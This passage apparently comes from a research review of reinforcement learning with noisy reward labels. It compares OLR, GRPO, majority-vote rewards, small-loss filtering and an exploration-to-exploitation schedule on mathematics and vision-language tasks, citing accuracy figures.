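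At 50% noise, more than 90% of the answers that OLR selected were correct. Leaving out either condition reduced this accuracy by about 20%. A method that ignores the labels and always rewards the majority answer scored 36.9, slightly more than GRPO did with either kind of wrong label. Training GRPO on half-wrong labels was therefore no better than rewarding the model's own majority answer, but OLR did better by combining the labels with the majority vote.

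Some standard remedies from image classification failed. One trains only on the examples with the lowest loss, assuming that their labels are clean, much as ROPO discards pairs with high losses. It reduced the score with 50% active labels from 35.5 to 18.1. Yang, Zhu and colleagues explain that in RLVR a low loss often means that all the answers in a group passed or all failed, so the model learns nothing from that group.

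OLR depends on the majority answer becoming correct as training proceeds. The theorem behind it assumes that the model initially gives the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong label, which may not hold when the wrong label is a common mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested majority answers as the only source of reward and saw lasting gains only with Qwen models specialised in mathematics. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science problems at first, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged on a single answer. OLR keeps the original labels for problems that don't meet its conditions, which should make collapse less likely. However, a subject in which the model is weak would be a harder test than mathematics.

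Another method keeps the labels unchanged and alters how varied the answers are. *From Exploration to Exploitation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trains models that process images and text, first rewarding varied output, so that the model does not settle on wrong labels too early, and later rewarding confident output. With half of the labels wrong, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's accuracy at locating items on a screen from 76.2% to 80.2%, but made almost no difference to its accuracy at recognising pet breeds (68.5% and 68.4%). When all the labels in the pet task were wrong, ordinary GRPO lowered accuracy from 59.2% to 54.7%, so the gains from wholly wrong labels in mathematics did not extend to this task.
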